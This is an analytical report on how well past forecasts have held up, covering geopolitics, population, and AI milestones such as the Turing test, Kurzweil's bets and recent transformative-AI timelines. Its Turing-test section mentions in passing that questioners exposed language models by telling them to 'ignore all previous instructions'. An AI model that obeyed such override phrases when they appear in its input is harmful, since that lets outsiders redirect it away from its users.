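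The conflict data mostly go against Huntington's theory of a clash of civilisations. In a 2000 study of disputes between states from 1950 to 1992, the political scientists Bruce Russett, John Oneal and Michaelene Cox found that distance, power, alliances and democracy explained who fought whom, and that a difference of civilisation added little. Huntington answered that their data stopped just as the period he was writing about began. That was a good objection at the time, but later wars have given his theory little support. Several of the deadliest, in Congo, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine, were mainly fought between people of the same civilisation. The American war in Iraq and the wars between Israel and Hamas fit it better.

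Ukraine is the clearest test because Huntington wrote about it directly. In 1993 he argued that if civilisation was what mattered, violence between Russians and Ukrainians was unlikely, since both peoples are mostly Orthodox Slavs. In his 1996 book he thought Ukraine was more likely to split between its Orthodox east and its more Catholic west than to fight Russia. His defenders point to Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and the separatist revolt in the east. But when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, the mostly Orthodox and largely Russian-speaking city of Kharkiv fought back.

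### The mood of the moment

*What we got wrong*, a 2019 essay from the EU's foreign policy think tank, the Institute for Security Studies, looks for patterns in failed forecasts. It gives several causes, including hope, fear, missing knowledge and warnings that proved wrong because people acted on them. The first cause it lists is "status quo bias", which means treating whatever is most striking about the present as a guide to the future. Its examples include Fukuyama and Huntington.

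The charge fits Huntington better. He developed his theory while Catholic Croats, Orthodox Serbs and Muslim Bosniaks were fighting one another in the former Yugoslavia, a war that closely matched his map. Fukuyama's original article, "The End of History?", appeared in the summer of 1989, months before the Berlin Wall fell and more than two years before the Soviet Union broke up, so those events could not have inspired it, contrary to what the essay says. Reform was well under way in Moscow and Warsaw by that summer, but he was still ahead of most observers.

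The institute's most useful example is its own 2012 outlook for 2030. Written just after the Arab Spring, the 2011 uprisings against Arab rulers, it predicted that world conditions would increasingly favour democracy, that the spread of human rights would make it harder for governments to justify using force, and that cyberspace would remain largely a place of free expression. Most of the uprisings ended in war or renewed dictatorship, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

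The Global Trends reports show the same pattern. In 2000, when oil was under $30 a barrel and Russia had defaulted only two years earlier, the council thought Russia would most likely stay weak and be linked to the rest of the world mainly through its seat on the UN Security Council. EUISS attributes this forecast partly to the loss of Russia experts in Washington after the Cold War and to too much attention to Russia's economy. In November 2008, a few months after the oil price had peaked, the council thought the Russian economy might approach the size of Britain's or France's if oil prices stayed high (*Global Trends 2025*, p. v).

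The 2008 report also appeared during an American banking crisis and forecast that the United States would be less dominant by 2025. By military and diplomatic measures, it probably is. Its share of world output rose from about 23% in 2008 to about 26% at market exchange rates, but fell after adjusting for price differences between countries. The 2012 report, published after three decades of rapid Chinese growth, said China's economy would probably overtake America's a few years before 2030. At market exchange rates, China's economy was about three-quarters the size of America's in 2021 and is now less than two-thirds.

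EUISS made the same mistake less than a year before COVID-19 emerged, when it cited the 2009 swine flu, which turned out to be mild, as an example of how fear makes people expect the worst from pandemics.

This error differs from trend extrapolation in that the forecaster extends a much shorter record. Farmer and Lafond used long cost records, while the 2012 outlook relied on about a year of protests. A political trend can also depend on a few people, so a new leader or a lost election can reverse it within months.

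### Why population forecasts do better

Population forecasts also extrapolate from past trends, but they have been far more accurate. In 1997 the US National Intelligence Council forecast more than 7 billion people by 2010, and the UN estimated that the world reached 7 billion in October 2011. In 2000 the council forecast 7.2 billion for 2015, and the actual figure was about 7.4 billion. A US National Research Council panel found in 2000 that nearly all the UN's forecasts of that year's world population, made since the 1950s, were within about 4% of the actual figure.

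Demographers divide people by age and sex and estimate how many in each group will have children, die or move, rather than extrapolating the total. A wrong estimate of births takes decades to change the total much. Errors for different countries also partly cancel out in the world total.

Population forecasts are less accurate for single countries and cities than for the world, partly because migration can shift much faster than total population. The National Research Council panel found that forecasts for single countries were off by an average of about 17% after 30 years. The Global Trends report of 2000 expected Russia to fall from 146 million people to as few as 130 to 135 million by 2015, but immigration and a recovery in births kept it at about 144 million. The report also projected 24.4 million people for Lagos, while later UN estimates put the city at around 13 million.

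Even an accurate population forecast is little help in predicting the effects of growth. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), one of the EUISS examples, correctly predicted that the population would keep growing quickly. It also predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve, but famine deaths fell as farmers grew more food.

The council's worst population forecast was for South Africa, where it expected AIDS to cut the population from 43.4 million to 38.7 million by 2015. The actual population that year was about 55 million. The forecast assumed that most people with HIV would go untreated, which depended on political decisions. In 2004, after years of resisting HIV drugs, the government started giving them out for free, and its programme became the largest in the world.

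## Forecasts about artificial intelligence made before 2016

Before 2016, people forecasting artificial intelligence had no starting point as solid as the living population that demographers use, because the machine the forecasters had in mind did not exist and nobody knew how to build it. Optimists mostly reasoned from the rising speed of computers, and sceptics from the many things people do without being able to explain how.

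The table covers well-known claims by optimists and sceptics. A forecast counts as late if the predicted event happened after the date given, or has not happened but still may. It counts as false if events have permanently contradicted it. A sceptic's forecast is false if a machine has done what the sceptic thought it would not. If an event has not happened by late 2026, the timing error is a minimum.

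| Forecast | Date given | State at that date | State in late 2026 | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1999): general-purpose robots do simple chores | 2010 | Robot vacuum cleaners, which did one job | A few early models, with human help | At least +16 |
| Moravec (1999): robots match the human intellect | 2040 | Not due | Software reasons well, robots lag behind | Open |
| Kurzweil (1999): assistants that understand speech routinely answer questions and handle transactions | 2009 | No | Yes for questions, less so for transactions | About +14 |
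| Kurzweil (1999): people use computers mostly by speech and gesture | 2019 | No, unless touchscreens count | The same | At least +7 |
| Kurzweil (1999): people begin to have AI companions | 2019 | Yes, on a small scale | Common | −2 |
| Kurzweil (1999): computers pass the Turing test | 2029 | Not due | Yes, in tests of 5 and 15 minutes | −4 |
| Kapor (2002): no computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Not due | False for short tests, open under the bet's rules | None |
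| Levy and Murnane (2004): driving in traffic resists automation | None | No date | False | None |

### Moravec's ladder

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published a timetable for robots in *Robot* (1999). He began with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He estimated that a computer needed about 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) to detect edges and motion as well as the retina does. The whole brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so he multiplied:

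1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

He expected four generations of robots, with brainpower comparable to a lizard's in 2010, a mouse's in 2020, a monkey's in 2030 and a human's in 2040. In a *Scientific American* article the same year, he wrote that the lizard generation would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish.

By 2010 millions of homes had a Roomba, which could only vacuum. In 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a humanoid household robot, with remote operators to guide it through chores it had not learned. Moravec's first generation of robots, which he forecast 11 years ahead, is therefore at least 16 years late.

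Robots were delayed by a lack of data to learn from, not by slow hardware. By the early 2000s, ordinary computers had the few thousand MIPS that Moravec allotted to a lizard, and even his figure for a human brain became affordable roughly when he expected. The internet holds an enormous amount of writing but no comparable record of physical experience, such as how it feels to pick up a wet plate.

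Moravec expected robots to do housework before they could reason, with reasoning arriving only in his last generation, but reasoning came well before housework. He was better placed than most people to foresee this, because he is known for pointing out that reasoning is easy for computers while seeing and moving are hard. Armstrong and colleagues note that AI researchers in the 1950s had assumed that whatever was difficult for people would be difficult for machines too. Moravec knew this was wrong, but his timetable still followed the order in which animals evolved.

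### Kurzweil on talking to machines

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 software assistants would routinely find information, answer questions and conduct transactions, using speech recognition and some ability to solve problems. Apple released Siri in 2011, only two years late, but it could do little beyond simple tasks such as setting a timer. No assistant really fitted his description until ChatGPT could hold spoken conversations in 2023, 14 years after his date, when Mullins's rule would have allowed a delay of three.

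His forecast about companionship held up much better. He wrote that by 2019 people would be beginning to have relationships with automated personalities, as companions, teachers and lovers. Replika, a chatbot that its makers sell as a friend, opened to the public in 2017. In 2025 the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that almost three-quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. The forecast was easier to meet because it said only that such relationships would be beginning, but few people in 1999 would have expected that much.

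The 2019 panel judged most of Kurzweil's claims for that year false. Several of those about conversation have since become true or nearly true, but others have not. Speech recognition is now excellent, yet people still type and tap far more than they talk to their computers, partly because few people want to dictate messages in public places such as trains.

### What counts as passing the Turing test

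Alan Turing forecast in 1950 that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner 30% of the time after five minutes. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled a third of the judges at an event in London. Even if Goostman counts, Turing's forecast came true 14 years late. Kurzweil did not accept that Goostman had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he posted a transcript to show the chatbot's weaknesses and expected a long period of dubious claims. In 1999 he had forecast that by 2019 reports of computers passing the test would be widespread but would not satisfy knowledgeable observers.

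The first convincing pass of the Turing test came in March 2025. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and then pick the human. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, and 36% of the time without those instructions.

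Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen later tripled the time limit to 15 minutes. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) reports that questioners then picked GPT-5, a newer model, as the human 59% of the time. Only the open model LLaMa-3.1 was tested at both time limits with the same instructions and the same kind of online participants, and its win rate fell from 65% to 56%. That drop could be chance, but it is what one would expect if people get better at spotting a machine the longer they talk to it.

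Their results also show how low Turing's 30% bar was. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with simple hand-written rules, won 27% of its five-minute games against online participants. Some questioners chose it as the human because they thought it was too rude to be an AI.

If the 2025 result counts, Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 was four years too late, well inside Mullins's window for a forecast made thirty years ahead. Kurzweil also expected people to keep arguing about whether such a machine really matched human intelligence, and they do. The philosopher and computer scientist Rapaport (2026) describes one camp that denies language models have passed the test and another that accepts they have passed but denies they are intelligent.

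### The Kapor bet

Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil in 2002 that no computer would pass by 2029. The stake is $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The published rules, *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), are much harder than the five-minute test. Three judges each spend two hours exchanging text messages with each of four candidates, one computer and three humans, which comes to 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to meet two conditions:

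- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- The judges rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three humans.

The second condition is hard to meet even for a perfect imitator. If the judges could not tell the candidates apart, ranked them at random and each called the lowest-ranked one a machine, the computer would pass a single trial only about 56% of the time. A session has at least three trials, and the rules do not set how many the computer has to pass. A perfect imitator would pass at least one of three about 92% of the time but all three only about 18% of the time. Before the final session in 2029, a committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a neutral member, or their stand-ins, will have to decide how many passes are required.

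Apparently nobody has held a test session for Kurzweil's bet yet. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) at one point gave him an 85% chance of winning. That seems reasonable, but two hours with a hand-picked judge is a large step up from 15 minutes with a stranger recruited online, and Jones and Bergen left longer tests and expert judges to future work.

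Kapor could still win the bet even though his main argument has not held up well. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), he argued that people learn mostly from having bodies, senses and feelings, and that most of this knowledge is tacit, so nobody writes it down. He thought a machine that learned from scanned books would lack this knowledge, and a smart judge could expose it by asking about "the quintessentially human". He conceded that a machine might win the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM's Watson did so in 2011.

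In the experiments, asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify the machine. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the models have read many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. The most accurate questioners typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, although they may have been better at the game to begin with. A judge who identifies the machine in 2029 may well use such tricks.

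Kurzweil conceded too much to Kapor about the limits of book learning. In his *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), he called this Kapor's most compelling argument and replied that machines would have bodies and learn from living among people. Text alone took machines much further than either man expected. Kurzweil also thought that a machine would need more than human intelligence to pass the Turing test, because an invented life story is harder to defend than a real one. But GPT-4.5 passed while still clearly worse than people at many tasks. Bergen told UC San Diego's news service, in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Passing it is therefore a smaller achievement than the 2029 forecast implied.

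### Turning left across traffic

The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a different reason for scepticism in *The New Division of Labor* (2004). They argued that computers do well at work that people can reduce to rules, unlike a truck driver's left turn across oncoming traffic, which requires making sense of cars, lights, signs and pedestrians all at once. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for such a turn.

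The state of the technology supported them in March 2004, when the best entrant in a US Defense Department race for driverless vehicles covered about seven miles of a 142-mile desert course. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. By 2010 Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles on California roads with a person ready to take over, and since 2020 Waymo has offered the public rides with nobody at the wheel.

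Levy and Murnane were therefore proved wrong about automated driving within roughly six to sixteen years. They gave no date, so there is no timing error to calculate. Their forecasts about employment, the subject of their book, held up much better. A truck driver who trusted them in 2004 has probably had work ever since. They also expected people to keep an advantage in what they called expert thinking and complex communication, and people did so for almost twenty years, until language models improved.

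Scoring favours the optimists here. Moravec's household robot could still arrive, which would make his forecast late rather than wrong, whereas a claim that something is out of reach for machines is permanently false once a machine does it. But someone planning for 2010 or 2015 would have done better relying on the sceptics' view of driving than on Moravec's view of housework.

### Ninety-five published dates

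Well-known forecasters are a biased sample. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to avoid this bias by using a database of 257 statements about the future of AI, going back to 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled the database by searching the literature. Ninety-five of the statements gave a date for AI that could match human thinking.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's date for a group. Some forecasts were for AI slightly below or above human level, and he left those dates unchanged because there were about as many of each. When a forecaster used a phrase such as "during this century", Armstrong had to guess whether it meant a range or a deadline.

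Experts' predicted dates for AI often differed by fifty years, and the standard deviation was 26 years even after leaving out dates beyond 2100. Armstrong and Kaj Sotala also tested the popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected the idea because only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

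The other joke, that AI is always twenty years away, held up better. Of 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of 33 forecasts by journalists, writers and other non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the two groups were indistinguishable, but Grace later found a spreadsheet error in this comparison, so the non-experts' figures are best set aside. The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed showed a similar cluster around twenty years.

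Always predicting that human-level AI is about twenty years away is a bad sign in a forecaster, because it suggests that the date was chosen for feeling safe. It is close enough to seem relevant but far enough off to leave little risk of embarrassment before retirement. Someone who said "16 to 25 years" in 1970 was naming 1986 to 1995, and someone who said it in 2010 was naming 2026 to 2035, which now looks quite plausible. A forecast repeated this way will eventually be correct, so its success is little evidence of insight.

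The sample also leaves out people who had no date to offer. Armstrong and colleagues mention a 1973 survey suggesting that experts who publish their dates may think differently from the rest of their field.

### What 170 experts expected

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts, and 170 of the 549 people they contacted replied. They invited people from two conference series, one on the theory of AI and one on general AI; members of the Greek AI association; and the 100 most cited authors in the field, 29 of whom replied. They asked each person for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a machine could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

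| Chance that such a machine exists | All respondents (median) | Most cited authors (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2024 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2050 |
| 90% | 2075 | 2070 |

As of late 2026, no machine can do most professions as well as a typical worker. AI writes software, translates and drafts documents as well as many people who do so for a living, but most professions also involve physical work. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. An AI that matched the typical worker at every one of those jobs would still be well short of matching workers at most jobs.

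This does not count against the survey, because a 10% chance by 2022 left a 90% chance of nothing by then. A straight line between the 10% date of 2022 and the 50% date of 2040 gives about 19% by 2026, so the respondents would not have been surprised either way. The median of 2040 cannot be judged yet, though many forecasters now expect an earlier date. The survey's main advantage over the 95 published dates is that its respondents had to state their uncertainty, so readers can see that the 2040 median came with a real chance of arrival as early as 2022 or as late as 2075.

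About 40% of the 170 respondents came from the conferences on general AI, whose members had chosen to work on the question. Their median date was 2040, compared with 2050 for the most cited authors. That gap is fairly small compared with the half century between each group's 10% and 90% dates.

### Right for the wrong reasons

Kurzweil based his date for the Turing test on two developments, according to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his 2005 book by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. Computers would become as powerful as the brain, and researchers would learn how the brain works from scanners whose resolution was doubling every year, then write software that copied it. AI Impacts points out that he never measured the progress of software in years, so he had no real grounds for expecting it to be ready at the same time as the hardware. In *Can we reverse-engineer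 the brain?*, an interview with O'Keefe (2013), he gave the same date, 2029, for a functioning artificial brain.

OpenAI built GPT-4.5 without scanning a brain. It trained a neural network, a program loosely inspired by nerve cells, to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, and then refined it with human feedback. Kurzweil's forecast for $1,000 computers also failed, but the date he predicted held up because two errors offset each other. Cheap computers improved more slowly than he thought, but companies could afford thousands of expensive chips and did not need to copy the brain. In November 2026 he told Fortune, for *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), that putting language into a machine had "already been done". He is right, though it was done in a way he had not described.

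The broader idea that faster computers would let machines learn what nobody could program held up much better. Moravec had argued in the 1990s that AI seemed stuck mainly because researchers had worked for decades with machines of about 1 MIPS. In 2012 a University of Toronto team won an image recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network. The team used a training method from the 1980s but ran it on two gaming graphics cards, which were far faster than the computers of that decade.

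Experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 did not clearly foresee that today's AI systems would depend on neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets together. When Müller and Bostrom asked them which approaches would contribute most to human-level AI, allowing more than one answer, about 48% chose cognitive science, 40% neural networks, 37% faster hardware and 36% large datasets.

Sceptics often correctly identified the obstacles to artificial intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that computers could not cope with ambiguity and context, and Armstrong and colleagues judge that he was right for the right reasons about the programs of his day. But he also suggested that digital computers might be near their limit. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody would write down the rules for making a left turn, and Kapor was right that hand-written rules would not produce a convincing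 human. All of them underrated the chance that a program could learn from examples what its programmers could not state.

Progress in AI was hard to date because it took both what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind", progress that follows predictably from work and money, and "insight", which needs an idea nobody has had yet. Their example of a problem whose solution nobody could date was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved in 2012. A forecaster in 2005 could extrapolate the improvement in computer chips, but could not foresee that researchers at Google would publish the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017.

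## What the record implies for present forecasts of transformative AI

Today's forecasters can measure working AI systems, while forecasters before 2016 were writing about machines that nobody knew how to build. The most important claims today concern transformative AI, which would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some informed people expect the decisive steps next year, others expect the effects to take decades, and both groups cite the record of older forecasts.

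### Three accounts of what comes next

The most detailed account comes from the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a leading company automates programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected the effects over ten years to exceed those of the industrial revolution. They described the scenario as one of many possible futures but said their goal was predictive accuracy, so it is fair to grade it. They thought 2027 was the most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later.

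The project has since become more confident. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They count this as achieved when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

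In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields could arrive as early as 2026. He thought it could then fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In a speech reprinted in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also told an audience of economists and bankers to expect rapid change.

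Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University take the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but never escaped human control. They argue that benefits and harms come when people put AI to use, so its effects will be slow even if its abilities improve fast. In slides on the essay, Narayanan says the transformative effects will unfold "over decades." In their newsletter of the same name, the two write that when people ask what 2027 will look like, they answer "pretty much like the world in 2025".

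| Account | Capability | Adoption | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI replaces the best human AI researchers, probably in 2027 | AI companies use it first, on their own research | Larger effects than the industrial revolution within ten years |
| Amodei | AI outdoes Nobel prize winners in most fields, as early as 2026 | Fast in medicine, less certain in poor countries | Decades of medical progress in five to ten years, and possibly mass unemployment |
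| Narayanan and Kapoor | Steady progress, but AI won't clearly beat trained teams at forecasting elections | Decades, at the pace of institutions | As large as electricity's, and as gradual |

The accounts differ most over adoption. Actual use fell short of all 13 forecasts in *Deep Shift* of how widely people would use a technology, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor. But the AI Futures Project's account requires very little adoption at first, because the first users are the AI companies, which already own the computers and employ the people who would have to work differently. A handful of firms can change much faster than hospitals, schools or the stock of cars on the road. The record of slow adoption is therefore strong evidence against quick effects on the wider economy, but hardly any evidence against the claim about AI research.

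### Three science fiction writers

Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. People often replied that past thinkers had been bad at predicting the future. He tested that reply in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, using Arb Research's scores for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein.

Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of what the three had written outside fiction, and hired contractors to help score the predictions. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no trend pointed to. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones. These are the results for predictions looking at least 30 years ahead:

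| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous ones | Hit rate counting them as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. Asimov also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thought Clarke was solid but hard to score, and that Heinlein looked unserious because many of his correct predictions were obvious, such as that nobody would travel through time. One of Heinlein's 17 difficult predictions with a clear result came true. Leech (2022) reached a similar verdict in Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*,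 which says the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

Karnofsky concluded that AI forecasts deserve attention. He argued that Asimov and the other writers had guessed casually, whereas people forecasting transformative AI had surveyed hundreds of researchers, spent thousands of hours on reports, and trained themselves to state probabilities that match how often they are right. He reasoned that if casual guesses come true up to half the time, careful ones should do at least as well, and that even a forecast no better than Asimov's would be worth taking seriously.

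Luu rejects both steps. He says Karnofsky raises the hit rate by excluding near misses, which Luu counts as wrong, and he points out that a hit rate on vague statements is weak evidence about precise ones. His complaint that Arb marked too leniently has some support. Heinlein forecast that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft through a continental radar net. Arb marked this correct, then agreed to change it to ambiguous after a reader objected.

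Luu also objects that a probability adds nothing unless it comes from knowledge of the subject. His example is a report for Open Philanthropy that estimated when AI training would match the computation behind a human brain. Karnofsky summarised it as giving transformative AI a better than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Luu noticed that the 2100 result depended mostly on how much cheaper computing would become. It was 34% with no further improvement in price and 88% with unlimited free computing, and nobody with deep knowledge of chips had chosen the price assumption between those extremes.

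Karnofsky's numbers support a weaker conclusion than he draws. Forecasts of transformative AI are claims about consequences, and the writers in Arb's data were right less often about technology's effects on the economy and culture than about what technology could do. Of the technology claims with a clear result, 110 of 216 (51%) were correct, compared with 61 of 173 (35%) of the others, and technology claims did better for each of the three writers. The lack of evidence about timing is a bigger problem. Only 25 predictions were difficult, purely about technology and definitely dated, and 11 of those came true. That is too few to show much about anyone's timing, which is most of what people now dispute about AI.

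Luu's conclusion doesn't quite follow either. A 10% hit rate on bold claims is terrible if the author sounded certain, but a 10% chance of a second industrial revolution would still justify a great deal of preparation. Luu writes that 10%, 50% or 80% by 2100 would all sound plausible to him as a plain guess. So he allows that transformative AI may be coming, but argues that people learn little more from elaborate reports than from a guess, and he seems right about the report he examined. Its middle date of 2055 now looks more likely to be too late than too early, but that wouldn't show that its method was reliable.

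Neither writer had evidence on whether careful forecasts about AI, with dates and probabilities, come true more often than casual ones. The dates in some of those forecasts have since passed.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters in early contests mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict how well AI would do a year later on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected a score of about 13%, but the best model reached 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have outstanding records on short-range questions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Two companies' models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

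In a survey that the website AI Digest ran at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the coming year. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, helped review their answers. The table gives the median forecasts. Most of the starting scores include OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared while the survey was open.

| Measure | Type | Start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
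|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | Capability | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | Capability | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | Capability | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | Capability | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Capability | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
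| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Adoption | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | Consequence | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The capability forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, and the least accurate, on hacking, was too low. Some forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because of the attention they would attract.

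The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure, since the three companies' actual revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct starting point, and it grew by a factor of 4.8. The forecasters had reason to guess high, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

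This is the opposite of the usual error about adoption, probably because AI companies sell to people who already have phones, computers and internet connections. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of adoption, because a few heavy users can produce a lot of it. Anthropic's coding tool reached over $500 million in annualized revenue within months of its release, while general-purpose agents that book trips and order food attracted few regular users.

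The forecasters overestimated public concern about technology, some of them by a lot, because they expected job losses and safety fears to alarm people. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its own models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", and it did. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate, but events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often.

### Grading *AI 2027*

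In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, comparing the actual speed of change on each measure with the speed they had forecast. They had expected the value of a leading AI company to reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after they published. OpenAI reached it in October, after six months, so progress on that measure was roughly a third of the forecast pace. They had also expected the best coding model to score 85% on SWE-bench by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue rate, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the $18 billion they had forecast.

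They estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as forecast, and by July 2026 newer data had raised the estimate to about 75%. A change they expected in 12 months would take about 18 months at 65% and 16 at 75%. Under Mullins's rule, a 12-month forecast can be about three and a half months late, so even at 75% their forecasts narrowly fail on average. They judged that most of their descriptive predictions were on pace, including one that early agents would impress in demonstrations but struggle to win regular users.

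People usually grade their own work generously, as Kurzweil did. Lifland and Kokotajlo rounded up in places, for example by accepting the "spirit" of a prediction that people would give coding agents instructions through office chat programs. An outside grader would still be better, but they published every number in a spreadsheet, and when different ways of averaging gave results from 58% to 84%, they chose one near the bottom.

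Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on his August 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like". More than a year before ChatGPT, he forecast models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American controls on chip exports. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date could take the essay for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about society were mostly wrong, even in direction, and that Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast. For example, he had expected AI propaganda to divide the internet into ideological territories.

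The essay is a single forecast that drew attention after it succeeded, and Karnofsky chose novelists to try to avoid this kind of selection bias. It also covered years when people did the research and AI improved through more computing power and better training. *AI 2027* uses the same method only up to the point where AI takes over the research, and nobody has a track record of forecasting beyond that point.

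### Three claims that someone could score

Most arguments about AI will be as hard to settle as the arguments about Kurzweil's forecasts unless people agree on measures now. The table rewrites one claim from each account, using thresholds chosen for this report. The people who made the claims have not agreed to these thresholds.

| Type | Claim as made | Version that can be scored | Starting level |
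|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI that can replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 | By 31 December 2027, Anthropic reports at least half of its research and development tasks at automation level 5 | 0% in late 2026 |
| Adoption | AI will take decades to transform the economy because people and institutions adopt it slowly | In August 2030, American workers use generative AI for less than 25% of their working hours | 5.7% in August 2025 |
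| Consequence | AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years of May 2025 | Before June 2030, American unemployment averages at least 10% over three months, and it has risen more since May 2025 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth | 4.2% in May 2025 |

The capability claim needs rewriting because nobody can observe which team a company would rather keep. Anthropic has published a chart showing how much of its research and development work AI does at each of several levels of automation. Narayanan notes that level 5, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, is still at 0%. Lifland and colleagues extended the same chart to get one of their dates, late 2027, so they should accept it as relevant. If they are right, a threshold of half the work at level 5 would be easy to meet. But Anthropic produces the figures and could redefine the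 levels or stop publishing them, so an outside evaluator would need to confirm the result.

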